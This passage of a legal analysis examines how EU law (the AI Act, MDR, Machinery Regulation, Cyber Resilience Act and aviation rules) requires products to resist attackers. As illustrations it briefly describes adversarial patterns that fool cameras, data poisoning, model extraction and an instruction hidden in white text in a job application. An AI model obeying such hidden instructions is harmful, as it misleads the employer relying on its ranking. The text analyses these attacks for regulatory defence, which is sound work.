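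The Commission can limit a duty only "to the extent" that the MDR gives equal protection, so it can limit some parts of Article 15 and keep the rest. For example, it could accept the MDR's clinical evaluation as proof of accuracy and leave the paragraph on attacks in force. That would save manufacturers some work without weakening security.

The August 2027 deadline makes a broader exemption harder to justify. The cybersecurity requirement in the proposed revision of the MDR would strengthen the case that the MDR is equivalent to the AI Act on break-ins and data theft. But if Parliament and the Council haven't adopted the revision by then, the Commission will have to judge the MDR by its current text.

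## Carrying the AI requirements into the law on machinery, vehicles and aircraft

Rosager Ludvigsen and Nagaraja wanted the 2021 draft's approach to attacks to spread to all EU product law. For products that contain AI, lawmakers can spread it by writing the AI Act's requirements into the law of another sector. Section B of Annex I to the AI Act lists the laws intended for this, which cover aircraft, cars, tractors, motorcycles, trains, marine equipment and, since July 2026, machinery.

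Medical devices stayed in Section A, so Article 15 will apply to them directly. The AI requirements for a forklift truck that uses a camera to brake for pedestrians now come through machinery law instead.

### How Section B works

The European Parliament and the Council of the European Union reworded Article 2(2) of the AI Act in 2026. Under the new wording, only Article 6(1) on classification, Article 60a on testing in real-world conditions, and Articles 102 to 112 apply to high-risk AI in Section B products. A company that makes an AI braking system for cars therefore has no duty under Article 15.

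Articles 102 to 109 of the AI Act instead amend eight sector laws, adding much the same sentence to each. When the Commission adopts detailed rules on AI safety components under one of these laws, it must take into account the high-risk requirements in Chapter III, Section 2 (Articles 8 to 15). This duty has applied since 27 July 2026.

The duty binds only the Commission, and only when it makes rules. If the Commission rewrites the rules on automatic braking in 2027, for example, it must consider the attacks listed in Article 15, but it could conclude that the existing vehicle rules deal with them well enough. If it does not change the braking rules, the duty never arises, because Articles 102 to 109 set no deadline.

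This restraint is defensible because authorities approve the design of an aircraft or a car before anyone may sell it. That procedure is more demanding than CE marking, and a second set of AI checks could disrupt it. For aviation, recital 44 of the Digital Omnibus on AI tells the Commission to respect the sector's technical features and not to interfere with its "existing governance, conformity assessment and enforcement mechanisms". This protects a system that works but also excludes the AI Act's rules on what authorities must know.

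The duty is also limited to safety components. A car's voice assistant normally isn't one, because it neither prevents accidents nor causes them by failing. An intruder might reach the brakes through the assistant without making it malfunction, so it is doubtful that the AI requirements would apply to the assistant.

### Aviation

The most visible work so far is in aviation. On 10 November 2025 the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, expressly in response to Chapter III, Section 2. According to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026), comments closed in March 2026 and the agency had not responded to them by 10 September. A second proposal will link the general specifications to the rules for individual parts of aviation. Until then, the requirements are not firmly established in the rules that manufacturers and airlines follow.

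The 2026 amendment widened the legal basis for this work by adding the duty to seven more articles of the European Union's main aviation law, including articles on air operations and aerodromes. EASA had already planned for this, since its terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, named aerodromes as an area beyond those in Article 108 of the AI Act.

EASA's proposal sorts AI systems by their authority, and Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes the agency as saying that the impact on safety is an additional criterion. Level 1 systems assist a person, Level 2 systems act under human oversight, and Level 3 systems may operate with little or no human intervention in real time. The first proposal stops at Level 2, but EASA extended its technical guidance to Level 3 in a draft concept paper of June 2026.

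This scale is only partly suited to attacks. A pilot may notice that a Level 1 assistant is recommending the wrong runway, whereas nobody may be watching a Level 3 system. But an attacker can also defeat a Level 1 system by altering the information that both the assistant and the pilot see, as the attacks on surgical video suggest.

A paper that EASA (2026) presented to Asian and Pacific aviation authorities has four themes, which are AI assurance, transparency, human oversight and ethics. Under assurance, EASA calls for robustness testing and controls on training data, and suggests asking applicants how they protected their datasets. It also suggests asking how they will detect cyber threats and misuse once the system is in service. These questions are useful, but the paper doesn't specify whether robustness tests should include a deliberate attacker. This matters because a system that copes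 with fog and a dirty lens may still fail if someone paints a pattern beside the runway that is designed to fool it.

An earlier EASA concept paper has a section of about three pages on information security for machine learning, compared with eleven pages on safety assessment. Page counts are a crude measure, and aviation also has separate information-security rules, known as Part-IS, for matters such as break-ins. The agenda of EASA's *Part-IS Implementation Workshop 2025* (2025) included a session on whether Part-IS is "an information security or a safety regulation", a question close to the dispute about the MDR.

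The 2026 paper recommends that authorities set up a group with knowledge of safety, certification, data, cybersecurity, law and human factors. This range is as broad as the list in Article 70(3) of the AI Act, but the recommendation is non-binding and addressed to authorities outside the EU.

### What the Machinery Regulation already requires

The Machinery Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, covers products from lawnmowers to industrial robots. It applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive. Product Compliance Institute's *EU Machinery Regulation Compliance* explains that there is no period for selling off old stock, so only machines that reach the market before that date can follow the old rules.

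Two parts of the health and safety requirements in the regulation's Annex III deal with attackers. Section 1.1.9, "Protection against corruption", is new. According to the text in IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements*, connecting another device to the machine, directly or remotely, must not lead to "a hazardous situation". Manufacturers must also protect safety-critical software and data against accidental and intentional corruption. The machine must record interventions in its software, so an investigator should be able to find out if, for example, someone has replaced a robot arm's control program.

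Section 1.2.1 revises an older requirement on control systems. Where appropriate to the circumstances and the risks, these systems must now withstand reasonably foreseeable "malicious attempts from third parties" that lead to a hazardous situation. The section also requires a log of interventions and new versions of the safety software, and authorities can ask to see this log.

These provisions are more explicit than the MDR, which mentions unauthorised access but not malicious third parties. They also apply to machines without AI. But like the MDR, they focus on safety, so they only cover attacks that create a hazard. An intruder who copies the design data from a machine tool but leaves the machine running normally does not create one.

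They also fit some attacks on learned models poorly. Suppose a thief wears a jacket with a printed pattern that stops a forklift's camera from detecting people. The thief hasn't connected a device or corrupted any software, so section 1.1.9 hardly applies. Section 1.2.1 could apply, but only if the manufacturer should have foreseen such an attempt. If an attacker poisoned the training data two years before the sale, a log of later changes won't reveal the problem, because the software on the machine is exactly what the manufacturer installed.

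The Machinery Regulation may also matter for surgical robots. Under Article 1(12) of the MDR, a device that is also machinery must meet the machinery requirements where these are more specific than the MDR's own requirements on design and manufacture. The article refers to the old Machinery Directive, but the new regulation replaces that directive, so from January 2027 the manufacturer of a console robot without AI will probably have to consider sections 1.1.9 and 1.2.1. These would give such a robot a clearer rule on attackers than the MDR alone does.

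### The request for more time

Four associations of machinery manufacturers asked the Commission to postpone section 1.1.9 and point (f) of section 1.2.1, on the log, until 11 December 2027, when the main duties of the Cyber Resilience Act start to apply. At first they also asked for at least two more years for the rules on outside assessment of machine-learning safety functions, but they dropped that request in early 2026.

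The best argument in *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity provisions* (2026) is that the standards were expected only in late 2026, a few weeks before the requirements apply. The paper also gives two cost estimates. The first puts compliance at more than €1 million for each platform architecture, a basic design that several machines share. The items add up to about €1.33 million, of which €1.2 million pays six full-time employees for two years. Much of that work would be necessary whatever the starting date. The second estimate is €5 million in additional costs for certain manufacturers, but the paper calls 70% of it "generic and unavoidable", which suggests that a later date would save much less.

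The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) opposed any postponement. According to IBF Solutions' summary, ETUC argued that manufacturers had known about the hazards of remote access since the 2006 directive, and that companies that had done nothing so far would do nothing with extra time. The second claim is too sweeping, since a small firm may be waiting for a standard. In July 2026 the EU amended the Machinery Regulation through the Digital Omnibus on AI without postponing either section. That autumn, the Swedish research institute RISE still gave 20 January 2027 as the starting date in its *Webinar*.

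### Moving machinery to Section B

The 2024 Act listed machinery in Section A, so Article 15 would have applied directly to the forklift's braking system. The Digital Omnibus on AI moved machinery to Section B but imposed a much stricter duty on the Commission than the one for aircraft and cars:

| | Medical devices | Machinery | Aircraft and vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the high-risk requirements reach the product | Directly | Through delegated acts that add them to the Machinery Regulation | Through sector rules, if the Commission makes them |
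| What the Commission must do | Nothing further is necessary | Ensure that the relevant requirements "are reflected" | Take the requirements "into account" |
| Level of protection | The AI Act's | "Consistent" with the AI Act's | Not specified |
| Deadline | 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2028 | None |

The Commission must add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation. These must reflect the relevant parts of the AI Act's Chapter III, Section 2, and of its Articles 17, 19, 72 and 73, which cover quality management, keeping logs, monitoring after the sale and reporting serious incidents. Article 15 is in Chapter III, Section 2, so its list of attacks should apply to machinery in some form.

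The word "relevant" leaves the Commission some choice. Annex III contains health and safety requirements, and the theft of a model does not endanger health. The Commission could therefore include data poisoning and altered inputs but leave out confidentiality attacks. This would return Article 15's requirements to something like the MDR's approach. The duty to keep protection consistent with the AI Act is an argument against this.

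Security may also get less attention than other subjects. The Northern Ireland Assembly's summary of the amendment gives six examples of the obligations that the new machinery rules must reflect, from risk management to incident reporting, but cybersecurity isn't among them. The list is illustrative, but the Commission might still treat sections 1.1.9 and 1.2.1 of the Machinery Regulation as sufficient, because cybersecurity is one of the few subjects in the AI Act on which that regulation already has rules.

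The number of machines the new rules will cover depends on the meaning of "self-evolving", which is unsettled. AI in machinery is high-risk under Article 6(1) only if the product needs an outside assessment. The Machinery Regulation requires one for safety functions that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". A system that keeps learning in the warehouse clearly qualifies, but the forklift's camera model may have stopped learning before it left the factory. If the term excludes such models, the forklift might not need a notified body or, from 2028, protection against altered inputs, unless it requires outside assessment for another reason. The manufacturers' associations complained about the uncertainty, and the Commission has consulted on the meaning.

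### What the transfer leaves out

The articles that the Commission must carry over concern the product and its manufacturer. Most of the AI Act's rules on other people's knowledge are missing:

| AI Act provision | Subject | Must the machinery rules reflect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Articles 8 to 15 | Technical requirements, including attacks and human oversight | Yes |
| Articles 17, 19, 72 and 73 | Quality management, logs, monitoring, incidents | Yes |
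| Article 4 | AI literacy of staff | No |
| Article 26 | Deployers' duties, including competent overseers | No |
| Article 31 | Staff of notified bodies | No |
| Article 43(3) | Reviewers' access to training data and the model | No |
| Article 70(3) | Expertise in national authorities | No |

The Commission can't fill these gaps in the delegated acts, because its new power only allows it to amend Annex III, which is about how to build machines. A requirement for authorities to employ cybersecurity specialists doesn't belong there.

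The forklift's manufacturer will have to design the braking system so that a person can oversee it. The AI Act won't require the warehouse to assign a competent person to oversee it, or to give that person the authority to take the truck out of service. Workplace safety law still requires employers to train their staff, but a general forklift course is unlikely to cover patterns that fool a camera.

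Notified bodies are a less serious problem. The AI Act's new codes for the products a body may assess start at AIP 0102, because 0101 would have been machinery. So no authority will check under the AI Act whether a machinery body understands AI. But the Machinery Regulation, like most laws based on the 2008 template, requires a body's assessors to know the essential requirements. Once its Annex III mentions data poisoning, assessors will have to know what that is. They may still lack the access that Article 43(3) of the AI Act gives reviewers.

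National authorities don't automatically gain this knowledge. An authority that supervises only machinery doesn't need the in-depth understanding of AI and cybersecurity that Article 70(3) requires. Many authorities will also supervise toys or lifts, which remain in Section A, so they will need the expertise anyway. Where an authority supervises no Section A products, Rosager Ludvigsen and Nagaraja's second claim, about expert regulators, stops applying to machinery just as their first, about attacks, begins to apply.

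### The gap before the delegated acts

Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, present the trade unions' case against the move. They describe a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind boxes. The driver brakes just in time, but there is no record of whether the sensors, the training data or the model failed. They argue that the move leaves manufacturers without equivalent rules on AI until the Commission acts, possibly for two years.

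Moving machinery out of Section A leaves a smaller gap than this suggests. The high-risk rules for Section A products also start on 2 August 2028, so a forklift manufacturer would have had no duty under Article 15 before then even if machinery had stayed there. Sections 1.1.9 and 1.2.1, including their rules on logs, will apply from January 2027. Ståhl and Romani are right that the Machinery Regulation has nothing comparable on training data or bias.

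If the Commission is late in adopting the delegated acts, Article 15 will still apply to toys and medical devices on the due date, whether or not anyone has prepared for it, but no equivalent requirements will automatically apply to machinery. The Commission's power to adopt the acts lasts until July 2031 and renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects, so a missed deadline would have no immediate legal effect on manufacturers.

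Parliament and the Council have two months to object to a delegated act, and either can extend this to four, so the Commission has to adopt the text by the start of April 2028 to be sure of meeting the deadline. If it waits until then, manufacturers will have four months to adapt their products to rules that Parliament or the Council could still reject. Ståhl and Romani want the Commission to act well before the deadline and to publish milestones, which would help manufacturers as much as workers.

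Manufacturers can use the AI Act's harmonised standards to show that their AI meets the machinery requirements, until machinery has its own. Ståhl and Romani object that a standard can explain how to meet a legal requirement but "cannot create a protection that the legislation itself does not guarantee". They are right. The Commission has also cited only one of the AI Act's standards, which covers quality management, so a forklift manufacturer can't yet use them to show that its camera resists altered inputs.

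### The savings that industry expects

DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026) calls the move a major win. The association, whose members represent more than 56,000 businesses, estimates that the move saves a typical small or medium-sized manufacturer up to €600,000 in duplicated compliance costs in the first year.

This is an industry estimate and an upper limit, and DIGITALEUROPE doesn't show how it arrived at the figure. It cites a March 2025 study of AI standards by Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, which came more than a year before lawmakers agreed on the move. The study therefore can't have measured what machinery manufacturers would save under the final text, which requires the Commission to bring back most of the requirements by August 2028.

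Section A products already go through a single conformity assessment, so the change will probably save less than removing a second assessment would. Manufacturers will follow one law's definitions and answer to one authority, and their notified bodies won't need a second designation. DIGITALEUROPE nevertheless attributes the saving to the end of "double conformity assessment", and EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), a more neutral account from a French occupational-risk organisation, also describes the change as one assessment instead of two.

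Testing a camera model against altered images costs about the same whichever law requires it. If a small manufacturer does save €600,000, part of the saving may come from tests it no longer has to do. EUROGIP concludes that the effect will depend on the content of the delegated acts, and the same applies to the savings.

The move also disadvantages manufacturers in a way DIGITALEUROPE does not mention. Under the new Article 2(2), the AI Act's rules on regulatory sandboxes apply to Section B products only once the sector's law has integrated the high-risk requirements. A company that wants to test its forklift's AI under an authority's supervision may have to wait until the Commission acts.

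## Security requirements for products without AI

Rosager Ludvigsen and Nagaraja imagine an attacker who hacks a light bulb in an operating theatre to target the surgical robot. The bulb contains no AI and isn't a medical device, so neither the AI Act nor the MDR requires its manufacturer to protect it against attacks. Only general rules for connected products could require that.

Four EU laws now contain security rules that apply to products without AI. The Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for most products that connect to a network. Rules under the Radio Equipment Directive cover many wireless products, and the General Product Safety Regulation has a clause on cybersecurity for consumer goods. The new Product Liability Directive deals with compensation for damage.

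### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, is the broadest of the four. It covers hardware and software that people normally or foreseeably connect to another device or a network, from baby monitors to operating systems. It includes unimportant products because an attacker can use one to get into a network and then reach a more valuable target (Recital 9).

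The manufacturer must assess the risks and provide an "appropriate" level of cybersecurity. Annex I adds specific requirements, which apply where the risk assessment shows they are relevant. The product must go on sale with no known exploitable vulnerabilities and with secure default settings. It must block unauthorised access, protect data and commands against tampering, and keep its basic functions available after an attack. The closest rule in the MDR, section 18.8 of its Annex I, is a single sentence about unauthorised access.

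Other duties continue after the sale. The manufacturer must list the product's software components, test its security regularly, fix vulnerabilities without delay and normally provide security updates free of charge. It must also publish a contact address for reporting flaws. This support must last as long as customers can expect to use the product, and at least five years unless the expected life is shorter.

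Most of the act applies from 11 December 2027, but the reporting duties began on 11 September 2026 and also cover products already on sale. ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) sets out the deadlines. A manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability or that a severe security incident has occurred, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The final report is due 14 days after a fix becomes available for a vulnerability, or one month after the second notification for an incident. Manufacturers submit the reports through a single online platform, which was running by 14 September (Markovic, 2026, *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*).

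An incident is severe if it could weaken the product's protection of important data or functions, even if it injures no one. The early warning must also state whether the manufacturer suspects a malicious act, so someone at the company has to consider that possibility on the first day. Under the MDR, a company can report a strange malfunction as a technical fault without anyone asking whether it was deliberate.

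Most manufacturers may assess their own products. Makers of security cameras, routers and certain other "important" products can do so only if they fully apply suitable standards or certification schemes, and makers of firewalls can't assess their own. The European Commission has announced the publication of a first European standard supporting the act (*First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*). If the other standards are late, more manufacturers will need a notified body to assess their products.

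Article 52(8) requires member states to give the authorities staff "with the necessary cybersecurity skills". This is close to what Rosager Ludvigsen and Nagaraja wanted from product law. According to Recital 23, people with those skills are in short supply, so the duty may be as hard to fulfil as the similar one in the AI Act. Manufacturers that violate the essential requirements can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

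### Radio equipment, consumer safety and liability

Delegated Regulation (EU) 2022/30 applied three requirements of the Radio Equipment Directive to many wireless products from August 2025. The equipment must not harm networks or misuse their resources, must protect personal data and privacy, and must help prevent fraud. The requirements do not mention attackers, although fraud implies one. The Cyber Resilience Act includes all the elements of these requirements. According to its recital 30, the Commission is expected to repeal or amend the delegated regulation, which would spare the manufacturer of a wireless baby monitor, for example, from having to follow both.

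The General Product Safety Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2023/988, has applied to consumer products since December 2024. The factors listed in Article 6 for judging whether a product is safe include cybersecurity features that protect it against "malicious third parties" whose interference could affect its safety. The MDR takes a similar approach but doesn't mention attackers. The Article 6 clause covers malicious software that overheats a USB mug warmer plugged into a computer, but not an intruder who only copies data.

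The Cyber Resilience Act won't entirely replace this regulation. Under recital 50, safety risks that follow from a security breach stay under the product's own safety law, or under the General Product Safety Regulation if no such law exists. The mug warmer's manufacturer would therefore follow the Cyber Resilience Act to keep malicious software out and the General Product Safety Regulation to limit the temperature if such software gets in.

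The Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, applies to products, including software, placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Courts must consider safety-relevant cybersecurity requirements when deciding whether a product was defective. The injured person doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. According to Recital 31 of the Cyber Resilience Act, a manufacturer could be liable if a missing security update made the product unsafe and caused damage.

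The directive also covers medical devices, so it could help a patient injured by a hijacked surgical robot. It is weaker at preventing attacks. The threat of a lawsuit may persuade a manufacturer to invest in security, but only if the manufacturer expects injured people to discover what went wrong. If a manipulated program misses a patient's tumour, the patient may never suspect an attack or a defect.

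The four laws differ as follows:

| Law | Does it name attackers? | Must authorities have security expertise? | Does it bind before sale? | Does it cover medical devices? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | Yes, as an "adversary" or "malicious actor" | Yes | Yes, from December 2027 | No |
| Radio equipment rules | No | No specific duty | Yes | No |
| General Product Safety Regulation | Yes, as "malicious third parties" | No specific duty | Yes | Not for risks that the MDR covers |
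| Product Liability Directive | Not in its test for a defect | No, courts apply it | No | Yes |

For radio equipment and consumer goods, the general EU law on market surveillance requires authorities to have competent staff and expertise, but it doesn't mention security. An authority could meet that duty with electrical engineers, much as an authority under the MDR could meet its duty with pharmacists.

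### The link to Article 15 of the AI Act

Some high-risk AI systems are also connected products, and their providers have to comply with both acts. Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act reduces the overlap. A product counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of the AI Act's Article 15 on three conditions:

1. The product meets the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements.
2. The manufacturer's procedures for handling vulnerabilities meet them too.
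3. The product's EU declaration of conformity demonstrates the level of protection that Article 15 requires.

The third condition limits this shortcut, because the provider must still show that its system reaches Article 15's level of protection. Suppose a program ranks job applications, and an applicant hides an instruction in white text telling the program to recommend them. A provider that has encrypted the data and fixed every known software bug will still struggle to show that level of protection if it has never tested the program against hidden instructions.

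Recital 51 of the Cyber Resilience Act supports this reading. It says the risk assessment for a high-risk AI system should consider "AI specific vulnerabilities such as data poisoning or adversarial attacks", and Recital 77 of the AI Act uses the same words. Neither recital mentions attacks that extract a model or its training data, but Article 15 lists them. A careful provider would still include them in the assessment, because the third condition refers to Article 15 itself.

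Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act doesn't affect the requirements for accuracy and robustness. If the program ranks applicants badly because they used an unusual page layout, a declaration under that Act isn't enough, and the provider must show separately that the program copes with such inputs.

Many providers can't use Article 12. The Cyber Resilience Act excludes medical devices, so the manufacturer of the X-ray program has to demonstrate compliance with Article 15 directly. According to Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, the Commission's guidance also excludes software that runs remotely and that the customer only accesses, because it is not a product with digital elements. The provider of the recruitment program can therefore use Article 12 if the employer installs the program on its own computers, but not if the employer opens it in a browser, even though the hidden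 instruction works equally well in both versions.

That guidance is not binding, but Jones Day expects market surveillance authorities and notified bodies to consult it for a consistent interpretation (*EU Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026).

### Whether general requirements protect a learned model

Most products with AI are not high-risk, so Article 15 of the AI Act doesn't apply to them, and neither does recital 51. One example is a video doorbell with a learned model that distinguishes people from passing cars and alerts the owner. Only the general requirements protect its model, and they suit some attacks better than others:

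| Attack on the doorbell's model | Closest rule in the Cyber Resilience Act | Covered? |
|---|---|---|
| An intruder replaces the model with a corrupted one | Access control, integrity of programs | Yes |
| A supplier's pretrained model contains planted errors | Due diligence on components from other companies | Largely |
| Someone poisons the manufacturer's own training data | Risk assessment during development | Partly |
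| A burglar wears a pattern that the model doesn't recognise as a person | Appropriate security for the risks | Doubtful |
| A rival copies the model by querying it many times | Confidentiality of data | Doubtful |

The burglar is the hardest case because the act protects data against unauthorised manipulation, and the burglar hasn't manipulated any data. The camera records the jacket correctly, but the model's output is wrong.

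The rule against known exploitable vulnerabilities might apply instead. The act defines a vulnerability broadly, as a "weakness, susceptibility or flaw" that a cyber threat can exploit. Researchers can find altered inputs that fool almost any image classifier, so a literal reading would keep nearly every product with such a model off the market, which can't be the intention.

A vulnerability is "exploitable" only if an adversary could use it effectively "under practical operational conditions". A printed jacket that works at the front door might qualify, but a change to individual pixels probably wouldn't if it only works when the attacker can already edit the camera's files. Laboratory tests with a fixed limit on pixel changes often miss this sensible distinction. The manufacturer still has to decide how often the jacket must work before the vulnerability counts as exploitable.

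Even then, the duty to fix vulnerabilities is hard to apply to learned models, because retraining the doorbell's model on pictures of the jacket may stop that pattern from working but leave the model open to the next one. The general requirements therefore protect the computer around a model well, but the explicit list in Article 15 remains useful for the model itself.

### The case for covering all products

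Rosager Ludvigsen and Nagaraja classify surgical robots, autonomous cars, smart electricity grids and connected household devices as "cyberphysical systems", which combine computing with physical parts. They suggest that some of their legal analysis of surgical robots applies to other such systems. In all of them, someone who controls the software can control what the machine does to people, so the manufacturer can't promise that the machine is safe if a stranger can operate it.

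The case for security requirements doesn't depend on AI. The attacks on the RAVEN II worked without a learned model, and even a motorised gate with simple software can crush someone's hand if an intruder takes control of it. If lawmakers care about attacks because attacks injure people, it is hard to see why they should address them explicitly only in products with AI.

The paper's light bulb example is also a good argument for a general law over separate improvements to each sector's rules. The safety of one product, such as a surgical robot, can depend on the security of another, made by a company that knows nothing about surgery. Rules for surgical robots, however strict, place no duty on that company, whereas the Cyber Resilience Act does.

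### Cost, duplication and vague duties

Security costs money even if nobody attacks the product. Suppose a manufacturer spends €100,000 a year, or €500,000 over five years, to monitor a product, fix its vulnerabilities and distribute updates. A company that sells a million light bulbs in that time would pay 50 cents per bulb, while one that sells 5,000 specialised laboratory instruments would pay €100 per instrument. General rules can therefore burden small firms and rare products most. The Cyber Resilience Act reduces this burden somewhat by simplifying paperwork for small firms and exempting them from fines for missing the 24-hour reporting deadline.

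Duplication is a more serious objection for products that already have detailed rules. In their analysis of the NIS 2 proposal on network security, Biasin and Kamenjašević argue that the problem is how to decide which law prevails, not the overlap itself. Under the proposal, a sector's own rules took priority if they were "at least equivalent", but the proposal didn't define that phrase. Because its reporting rules differed from the MDR's, a manufacturer could argue either that the MDR's rules were equivalent or that they weren't.

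Lawmakers have kept using similar tests. The Commission may limit the Cyber Resilience Act where a sector's rules give "the same or a higher level of protection", and the 2026 amendment to the AI Act contains a comparable power. Because the Commission now decides at EU level, there is no risk of 27 member states reaching different answers, but it still has to compare laws that differ in wording and in what they protect. In recital 4 of that amendment, the European Parliament and the Council of the European Union warn against overlaps, inconsistent interpretations and divergent enforcement.

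Vague duties can also produce uneven results. The first network security directive, from 2016, left member states to decide which organisations were essential enough to regulate. According to figures that Biasin and Kamenjašević cite, Finland identified 10,897 and Italy 533, largely because Finland counted so many healthcare providers. The comparison is imperfect, since a directive leaves countries more freedom than a regulation does, but 27 national authorities will also have to decide what an "appropriate" level of security means for a doorbell. Copying Article 15 of the AI Act into more laws wouldn't help, because it also relies on the word "appropriate".

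The last objection is that much of Article 15 would make no sense for products without AI. A connected kettle has no training data to poison and no model to copy. A bandage has no software at all, so a duty to consider attackers would only add paperwork. The proposal to extend the draft's approach to "all product regulation" is therefore too broad if taken literally.

This objection rules out only the literal version. Lawmakers could keep the method of naming the attackers and the likely attacks, and change the list to suit the product. The Cyber Resilience Act largely does this for connected products, with secure default settings and software updates in place of data poisoning. It applies only to products with a data connection, so it doesn't cover the bandage. The objections about cost and duplication still count against adding another general law.

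### What the existing laws leave out

The Cyber Resilience Act will put both halves of the proposal into effect for most connected products by December 2027. Manufacturers will have an explicit duty to make their products resist attackers, and authorities will have to employ people with cybersecurity skills. The act doesn't require those people to understand AI, so an authority may have staff who can find a flaw in a doorbell's password check but nobody who can test its AI model.

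The largest gap concerns surgical robots without AI, the product that prompted the proposal. Neither Article 15 of the AI Act nor the Cyber Resilience Act covers them. Machinery law may fill part of the gap from January 2027. The liability directive will help some injured patients, but the manufacturer's main security duties before sale will still come from the MDR.

Recital 25 of the Cyber Resilience Act justifies excluding medical devices on the grounds that the MDR already addresses cybersecurity risks and that specific guidance has existed since December 2019. The second reason is weak because the guidance isn't binding. Recital 27 states that aviation's existing certification process ensures the level of assurance the Act aims for, but recital 25 doesn't claim this for the MDR. Medical devices also didn't have to pass the test of "the same or a higher level of protection", because Article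 2(2) excludes them outright.

The exclusion could also cover a robot's accessories, since the MDR applies to accessories to medical devices too. Rosager Ludvigsen and Nagaraja count the encrypted connection, the local network and the surgeon's screen among these accessories. If they are right, all of these would fall outside the Cyber Resilience Act. Their reading seems too broad for ordinary equipment, because the MDR's definition covers only items that their manufacturer intends for use with particular medical devices. A standard hospital router would remain under the Cyber Resilience Act, while a router designed and sold for one model of robot might not.
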